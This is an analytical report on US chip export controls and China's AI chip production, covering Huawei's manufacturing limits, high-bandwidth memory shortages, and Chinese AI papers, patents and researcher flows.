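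The scale of the renting is hard to establish because data centres rarely name their tenants, and estimates of China's compute leave it out. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The November rule may not close the rental loophole completely, because its limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites, which would be little use for one big training run but quite good for experiments or for serving customers.

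Stockpiles are the simplest gap in the controls, since the rules don't cover chips already in China. China has the A800s and H800s, and analysts estimate that Nvidia also sold it about a million H20s in 2024. Together, those H20s have the computing speed of only 150,000 H100s, though their fast memory makes them more useful than their speed suggests. Stockpiled chips lose value as newer ones appear.

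Chinese factories also stockpiled equipment. They could still buy machines for making older kinds of chips, and some of those machines also work for more advanced chips. China spent nearly $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, though much of that went toward making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Stockpiled machines can matter for longer than stockpiled chips because a factory can use the machines for many years if it can get spare parts and repairs.

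### Beijing's countermeasures

China's first official concern about Nvidia was security. In July 2025, shortly after the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later restricted the H200.

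Beijing may sincerely worry about security, since some members of the US Congress wanted to require location tracking in exported chips. But it also wants companies to buy Chinese chips, because H200 purchases by companies such as Alibaba take orders from Huawei, and Washington could stop the supply again at any time. The case-by-case licences look like a compromise under which the big companies get enough Nvidia chips for their most demanding work but have to use Chinese chips for much of the rest.

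China's strongest response has been to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, weapons and some chipmaking machines. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. In October it announced a much broader system modelled on the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and officials would review applications involving advanced chips case by case.

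The threat worked, at least for a time. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a new rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The chip controls stayed in place, and export controls were still in dispute when the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The threat of rare earth restrictions may therefore do more to deter new US controls than to get existing ones lifted.

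China has so far only discussed restricting foreign access to its best AI models. Its list of controlled technologies has included some AI software since 2020, which gives Beijing a legal basis for restrictions. But nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, and Chinese developers have won most of their foreign users by giving models away. A ban would make more sense if a Chinese model were clearly ahead of the American ones.

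### Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese executives have said that the export controls hold them back. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at under 20%, and blamed a shortage of compute for research. Executives have an interest in blaming outside constraints, but they gain little politically by saying that the controls work, because Beijing prefers to say that they have failed.

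DeepSeek also delayed the successor to R1 in 2025, reportedly after it struggled to train the model on the Huawei chips that officials had encouraged it to use. Without American controls, DeepSeek would probably have trained on Nvidia chips from the start, and Beijing would have had less reason to object.

It is hard to estimate how much compute China would have had without US export controls. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications give a rough idea of demand. If all of them were as powerful as the H200, they would nearly triple China's total compute at the end of 2025. But at $27,000 each, they would cost about $92 billion, almost as much as the highest estimate of all Chinese AI investment that year. The applications may also overstate demand, because companies may have asked for more chips than they expected to buy and some applications may overlap.

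Even without export controls, China would have remained well behind because American companies had far more to spend. But Chinese spending was low partly because the best chips were not for sale there, and investors might have invested more if they had been. Without the controls, China might plausibly have had two or three times its present compute, still well short of the American total. This is a guess that nobody can test properly, because the controls changed every year, smugglers undid part of their effect, and since 2025 the Chinese government has kept out chips that the US government would have allowed to be sold.

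The controls have very probably slowed Chinese developers down, but how much is much less clear. They do not account for the whole gap in compute. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia was free to sell to China until October 2023, so R1's success does not prove that the controls failed, despite frequent claims in early 2025 that it did.

### Do they make China more self-reliant?

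Critics say the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that cutting China off would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He had billions of dollars at stake, but his prediction has partly come true. Chinese companies that once bought almost only Nvidia chips now buy many Chinese ones and pay engineers to adapt software to them. Each new customer also gives Huawei money and experience for its next chip.

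Beijing would have wanted its own chip industry even without US export controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and in 2021, a year before the chip controls, nineteen of the world's twenty fastest-growing chip companies were Chinese. Earlier American sanctions on Huawei may explain some of that growth, because they had already frightened Chinese buyers. Without any sanctions, the government would probably have kept funding chipmakers while AI companies kept buying from Nvidia. The controls gave those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, as officials had long wanted.

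Once Washington allowed sales of the H200 in 2026, Chinese companies tried to go back from Huawei to Nvidia, but Beijing stopped most of them. This suggests that Chinese chips still cannot compete with Nvidia's on quality, and that easing the controls no longer does much to slow China's drive for self-reliance. Washington might have kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips by selling freely in 2022, but it probably cannot do so now.

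The claim about efficiency is weaker. Companies with few chips have good reason to get more out of each one, as DeepSeek and Z.ai have done. But American companies also work hard at efficiency, because it saves them billions. Chinese developers had less money, so they would have looked for savings even without the controls. They also publish many of their methods, which American competitors can then use on far more chips.

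US export controls can slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. Which effect matters more for AGI depends largely on how soon AGI is developed. If it is a few years away, Chinese developers will have to pursue it with the chips they can get today, and the shortage will hurt them. If it takes fifteen years, they may be using chips from an industry that the controls helped to build.

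## Whether China can make its own AI chips

China already makes AI chips, but too few, and they are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. Huawei also needs foreign technology to make them, including Dutch machines and, for some chips, South Korean memory.

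### The steps and who leads them

Engineers design a chip's circuits on a computer. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers by lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern. The factory builds up the transistors in layers and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Programmers then need software to run AI models on the finished chip.

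| Step | Leading supplier | Best Chinese alternative | How the alternative compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei | Its newest AI chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Aishengna | It delivered its first five machines, of an older type, in 2026 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | It fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
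| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT | 20–30% of its newest chips work, compared with about 70% |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | They have decades of experience, but less with the largest AI chips |
| Software | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei | Its software is years less mature |

China has plenty of chip designers, although two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, make the leading design software. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, but much of that difference comes from limits on what Huawei's suppliers can manufacture.

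Packaging is one of China's strengths. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese plants for decades, and US export controls don't cover many of the tools for joining dies together. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations, and most of the gain will have to come from putting more or larger dies in each package. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should then roughly match a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024.

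### Printing small circuits without EUV

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. China has never been able to buy one. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these are immersion machines, which focus the light more sharply through a layer of water.

A DUV machine cannot print a modern chip's finest lines in one exposure because they are too close together. Factories therefore use multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, so that the later lines fall into the gaps between the earlier ones. The method definitely works. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, before it used EUV commercially, and SMIC makes chips of that class today. (These figures are names for generations of technology, not measurements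 of anything on the chip.)

But each extra exposure takes more machine time, coating and etching, and must line up almost perfectly with the others. A factory with the same number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers, and each wafer costs more and has more faulty dies. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

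Faults do the most damage to large dies, because a bigger area is more likely to contain one. If faults fall randomly across the wafer, the share of working dies (the yield) is roughly:

yield = e^(−faults per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same fault rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the newer 950. The higher share of working dies is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller, although that left less room for circuits.

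SMIC also cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip found that SMIC had improved its density but was still well behind in energy efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

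Even SMIC's older process depends on imported lithography machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines and that China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. Dutch export controls still allow China to buy one model of immersion machine, though some members of the US Congress want to stop those sales.

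Chinese replacements are at an early stage. The Shanghai company Aishengna delivered its first five immersion machines to factories for testing in summer 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China can make about five such machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that its EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. In October, a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and a weaker source slows printing because each exposure needs a certain amount of light. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the start-up's source is three to five years from mass production.

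Chinese companies do better at making the machines that etch circuits and deposit thin films. James notes that they outsell the American company KLA in both, but KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so this is weak evidence of how they compare with the leaders.

### The memory shortage

HBM is hard to make because each stack has several memory dies joined on top of one another. SK Hynix earned half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron earned nearly all the rest.

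CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned in October to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that then earned the most revenue. It went ahead although only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips met specifications, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In tests, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, yet CXMT expects to charge more than foreign suppliers do. It would be unlikely to sell such a product if its customers had a good alternative. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their own chip prices by 20% to 50%.

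Huawei relied on foreign parts for the last two years. According to The Decoder, it stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, which it ordered through another Chinese company to get around US export controls. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this memory to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese suppliers and smugglers.

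Huawei has already adapted its chips to the shortage. Half of its expected 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use slower memory, similar to that in phones. Huawei calls this memory HBM of its own design, but in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei will make far fewer 950DTs, which have the same processor but much faster memory.

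### What Huawei's output comes to

The output of an AI chip line depends on five numbers:

yearly output = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × performance per chip

Estimates for the Ascend 950 in 2026 are:

- **Wafers:** 240,000. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them.
- **Dies per wafer:** about 143, which is how many 400 mm² dies fit on a standard wafer.
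- **Yield:** 35%, from the phone-chip example. SMIC's real yield may be quite different.
- **Dies per chip:** two.
- **Performance:** about 0.5 H100-equivalents.

240,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.5 ≈ 3.0 million H100-equivalents

That would be six million chips, four times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. If these inputs are roughly right, SMIC can make far more processors than Huawei can get memory for. Epoch AI therefore starts from the memory:

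| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These chips together have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

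The estimate for smuggled memory is speculative, and forecasts of Huawei's production have changed a lot. In September 2025, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each. But even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would produce 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much as Nvidia. This count is too strict because it excludes the 950PR, whose memory probably also comes from China. Including that chip raises the figure to about 2%.

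Other Chinese designers add to the national total. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it also needs SMIC's wafers and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of China's production, which would make the total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

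### Running and training models on Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, in a two-hour sample, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, answers typically began after 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user.

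This is fast enough for a good commercial service, though it relied heavily on caching. The system reused results from earlier requests for 97.2% of the input, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources its Ascend inference code"). A fully loaded chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second, including reused ones, but newly processed only about 26,000 of them. DeepSeek estimated that each chip would earn about 118 yuan ($18) an hour at its off-peak prices. If a chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would earn that much in about seven weeks of constant use, before the cost of servers, power and staff.

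A company can switch to a new chip more easily for running a finished model than for training one. The finished model's parameters no longer change, so engineers can give an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip the same prompt and compare the answers. They only have to adapt the operations that model uses. Different groups of chips serve different customers, so a fault in one group leaves the others working. The company can also divide the work between two Huawei chips. Reading a long prompt takes mostly arithmetic, which suits the 950PR, while writing the answer depends more on fast memory, which suits the 950DT.

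In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every batch of data, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all of them. The software must also calculate how to change each parameter, and small errors can build up over weeks and ruin the model. Researchers keep trying new model designs, which need new code. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, already has well-tested code for most of this work, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has much less. When DeepSeek struggled to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, even engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a training run.

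Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system is designed to link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that may become congested.

Some Chinese developers have trained large models without Nvidia chips:

- Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding tests, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*.
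- China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, has 285 billion parameters and trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that its researchers redesigned the model to suit them.
- Z.ai's image generator GLM-Image is among five models trained on local chips that Shen (2026) lists in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

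James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that a Huawei-led team has also used 1,000 Ascend chips to carry out the later stages of training on a DeepSeek model. That is a much easier task than pretraining.

So Chinese-designed chips can train a large model from beginning to end. But they may not be wholly Chinese, since a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. The cluster that trained Xing4.1-Preview is also small, equivalent to about 6,200 H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would take about ten months to repeat GPT-5's training. None of these examples is a flagship language model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

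This may change as DeepSeek and Huawei improve the software together. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. They consider that technology already mature, whereas Epoch AI thinks it is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's live service supports Shan and Patel's view for running models, but there is no comparable evidence yet for training frontier models.

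### When supply might catch up

Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's production until about 2028. CXMT will probably increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, but by then Huawei's weaker processors will be a bigger constraint than memory. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, it would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

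Meeting Chinese demand is easier than matching Nvidia. In the optimistic scenario, one year of Huawei's production could match either the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD have asked to sell to China or the industry ministry's 2030 target of roughly ten million H100s. China might therefore meet much of its everyday demand by about 2030 while its leading developers still have far less compute than American ones. But demand will probably have grown by then.

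*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity for 7-nanometre chips as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter. But at the yield assumed above, all the Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would need only about 3,600 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Wafers would be the main constraint only if SMIC's yield or capacity were much lower than these estimates, or if Huawei obtained much more memory.

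Low and colleagues think the crucial question is when China can make its own lithography machines. Using ASML's history as a guide, they expect Chinese immersion DUV machines to be in large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicts faster progress, with fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030.

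The EUV forecasts may disagree less than they seem to, because ASML took 13 years to get from its first pre-commercial EUV machines to commercial chip production. China could move faster, since it knows that EUV works and has generous state funding, but it has to replace much of ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers. The forecast dates matter most if foreign governments stop sales of DUV machines and parts to China, because SMIC could then struggle to expand production even with its present technology.

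Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using much older technology. But a stack works only if every die in it works. If the factory didn't test the dies before joining them, then at the fault rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² AI dies would. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

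China's best chance of a quick improvement is in memory. If CXMT raised its HBM yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get nearly three times as much usable memory from the same wafers, without new lithography machines. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already includes some progress of this kind.

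## Papers, patents and researchers: China's research output

China is much stronger in researchers than in chips. It publishes more AI papers than any other country and grants about three-quarters of the world's new AI patents, but American organisations still release more of the models that experts consider important. Most of the latest figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI. The figures for ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, come from the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

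| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 | 41 | 46 | No total (Britain 9, Germany 8) |
| ICLR papers, 2026 (top 50 institutions only) | 44% | 32% | Under 10% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 2 |

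### Counting papers

Stanford HAI uses software to pick out papers about AI from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. It found about 258,000 for 2024, including journal articles, conference papers and unreviewed drafts. A routine article in a minor journal counts as much as a breakthrough. The count understates China's output because it covers only papers in English.

OpenAlex also had no country for 39% of the 2024 papers. If those papers were distributed across countries like the rest, China's share would be about 29%, Europe's 18% and America's 12%. America's share fell by three percentage points in the year that the number of papers without a country jumped, so some of the fall may be due to missing data.

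Conference papers are a better guide to quality because reviewers reject most submissions. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to KrASIA. China does less well when selection is stricter. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of the author affiliations on ordinary ICLR papers and American ones about 30%. Among the 4% of papers that the organisers chose for a talk, American institutions had about 40% and Chinese ones about 30%.

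None of the three papers that won or nearly won ICLR's top award in 2026 came from China, but a few prizes are weak evidence of a country's research strength. Chinese teams have won other awards. AI World reported that researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led a paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025.

The next NeurIPS figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend that year's conference and stop recognising papers accepted there. Chinese researchers may largely ignore this. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("IJCAI 2026 in review") reports that they submitted the most papers to another big AI conference even after a Chinese computing society had downgraded it. Many of them could not get visas to attend, so a count of attendees would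 have missed them.

### One paper, four results

Papers with authors in several countries can change the ranking. Suppose three authors at three Chinese universities write a paper with a fourth at Stanford:

| Method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full count by country | 1 | 1 |
| Full count by institution | 3 | 1 |
| Fractional count | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First author only, if that author is in China | 1 | 0 |

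Stanford HAI uses the first method, so its figures for the 100 most cited papers add up to more than 100. It also lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of those papers.

The 44% and 32% for ICLR come from the second method. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, the computer scientist who compiled them, gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first with 332 papers, but it supplied the first author of only 174 of them. When he split the credit for each paper among its institutions, mainland China had 28.1% of the total and the United States 28.3%.

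The counting method explains only part of that change. The first pair of figures covers just the 50 most productive institutions, while the second covers all of them. Leaving out smaller institutions probably favours China, because the four most productive universities are all Chinese. Adding Hong Kong to the fractional count would put China slightly ahead again. The two countries were therefore roughly level at ICLR.

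The choice of method matters a lot for the United States and China because their researchers often work together. The two countries produce more joint papers than any other pair, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

### Citations close to home

Researchers tend to cite people they know, and many of those people work in the same country. Suppose two countries each publish 100 equally good papers, with ten references in each paper. If authors in the first country cite compatriots eight times out of ten and authors in the second do so five times, the first country's papers receive 1,300 citations and the second's receive 700.

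China's share of citations may therefore partly reflect habit and the large number of Chinese authors, but that isn't reason to dismiss it entirely. China's papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 for 2021 to 41 for 2024, while America's fell from 64 to 46. Papers usually need readers in many countries to be cited that often. The 2024 list is still provisional because recent papers have had little time to be cited.

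### Patents

China's share of new AI patents has risen from under 20% in 2015 to 74%. Patents show China's largest lead of any of the counts, but they are probably the least useful for judging frontier AI, because patent offices apply different standards and a patent does not show that anyone uses the invention.

For years, local governments in China also paid people and companies to apply for patents, sometimes more than the application cost. In 2021 the national patent office told them to end payments for applications that year and to phase out payments for granted patents by the end of 2025. Patents can still help a company qualify for a lower tax rate. Some of the patents granted in 2024 would probably exist without these incentives, but we can't tell how many from the totals.

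One measure of a patent's influence is how often later patents cite it. By this measure the ranking reverses, and the United States leads China. According to Stanford HAI, American patents have received 52% of all citations of AI patents since 2010, Chinese patents 30% and European patents 4%. After ten years, 44% of Chinese AI patents still have no citations, compared with 19% of American ones.

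However, this measure favours the United States. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know about, so their patents have long reference lists, and patents in every country mostly cite domestic ones. The data also go back to 2010, so they include years when the United States had a much larger share of new patents. Chinese filings seldom cite American patents, but American filings often cite Chinese ones, so at least some Chinese patents have influence abroad.

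### Notable models and unpublished research

Of these measures, the count of notable models most closely reflects frontier AI research. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for a new best result, historical importance or many citations. A model counts toward a country's total if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

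A flagship and a small specialised model each count once, so the totals of 30 models for China and 50 for America do not measure the relative quality of their AI. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds older models it had missed. The Next Web (2026) wrote that China's count had doubled from 15 in a year, but the figure of 15 came from an earlier version of the list. In the updated data, releases fell in 2025 in China and every other major region.

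Companies released 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities released one. Yet papers written solely by company researchers made up six of the 100 most cited for 2024, down from 19 for 2022. Companies still do important research but publish less of it. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models.

This secrecy probably makes the United States look weaker in the paper counts than it is. Companies write a larger share of American AI papers than of Chinese ones, and the leading American developers say little about how they train their models. Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, often with detailed reports. If OpenAI makes a discovery and keeps it secret, and DeepSeek later finds the same thing and publishes it, only China's paper count rises.

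### Where top researchers come from and work

Studies of AI talent usually trace the careers of researchers who published at a leading conference. They treat the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin, which is usually right but misclassifies people who went abroad for that degree.

The best-known series on where AI researchers study and work starts with the NeurIPS 2019 conference. Researchers at the Paulson Institute, a think tank that works on US-China relations, drew 175 of its papers at random and traced their 675 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. China had educated 29% of the authors, the United States 20% and Europe 17%. But 59% of the authors worked or studied at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. More than half of those educated in China were at American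 institutions.

By 2022 Chinese graduates were nearly half of the sample. Chinese institutions' share of the authors had risen to 28%, and American institutions' share had fallen to 42%. The United States was still the most common place to work, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. People from China made up 38% of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 27% three years earlier.

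The Economist repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025 and found that half of the researchers had started their careers in China, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports. The share who started in the United States had fallen from 20% to 12% since 2019. Because the conference accepted nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, the number of researchers who started in the United States probably more than doubled, but the number who started in China grew much faster.

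Broader counts of researchers favour China even more. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* says China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. The AI Index calls the United States home to more AI talent than any other country, but the data behind that claim exclude China.

### How many stay in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and the other six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs.

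This number was surprisingly high after years of visa delays, travel restrictions and failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists. It is close to the older pattern, in which nine out of ten Chinese people who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to CSET. With only 100 people in the sample, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

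A few returnees can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot. Another also started a company, two became leaders at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

The study followed people who had already reached the United States by 2019, so it excluded students who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of the best Chinese graduates now stay in China, though they call the data limited. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This suggests that the United States has become less attractive to researchers in general, or harder for them to enter, but the data do not cover talent in China and so are a poor guide to Chinese students.

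### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek shows what a Chinese company can do with researchers who stayed in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people who wrote the company's first five major papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors.

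Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers are known, 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. This group included ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers, so most of the core team had spent some time abroad.

Half of DeepSeek's core team had at least 1,200 citations each by 2026, contrary to some early press stories that portrayed the authors as unknown beginners. The 80 authors with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, though a few highly cited researchers can raise such an average a lot. DeepSeek's success had also raised its authors' citation counts.

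Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most went back. These figures don't contradict the finding that 87 out of 100 stayed, because the two studies start from different people. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in America and counted how many left. The Hoover study covered people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so many of them were in China, and it doesn't measure what share of all Chinese researchers return.

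Together, the studies suggest that the United States keeps most of its established Chinese researchers, while China depends on it less to train new ones. Stricter American visa rules would therefore do little to stop companies like DeepSeek from finding staff, and could do more harm to American developers, who employ many Chinese graduates.

### Pay

American companies also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid fourteen times a year, or between $100,000 and $200,000 annually. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American companies pay about twice as much. Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why so many Chinese researchers stay in the United States.

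DeepSeek could now afford to close the pay gap. Paying all 356 researchers named on its papers $350,000 a year would cost about $125 million, or roughly half a per cent of the money it raised in 2026. It would find it harder to match the computing power they would have at OpenAI, which may matter as much as salary to a researcher with ideas to test.

### What a lead in volume predicts

In computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret and produce images, Chinese researchers published many papers before they led the field. An opinion article in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that until about 2021 Chinese universities mostly adapted other people's ideas. The most influential work done in China came from Microsoft's research lab there, including ResNet, a design for image recognition. A team from Peking University and ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2024 for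 a new way of generating images. The award fits a plausible pattern in which researchers train by writing many ordinary papers and later write exceptional ones, though one prize does not prove leadership.

Publishing more papers did not put China ahead in language models. China was already publishing more AI papers than the United States when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Chinese companies still had to catch up. The pattern is even clearer in Europe, which publishes more AI papers than the United States and receives more citations, but released two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States.

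The number of papers a country publishes mostly reflects how many trained people it has. Those people can understand a new method soon after it appears, reproduce it and staff dozens of competing companies. Given China's output, its developers will likely stay close behind any advance that becomes public. Europe also has many such people, but it has few companies willing to spend billions on training models, while China has several.

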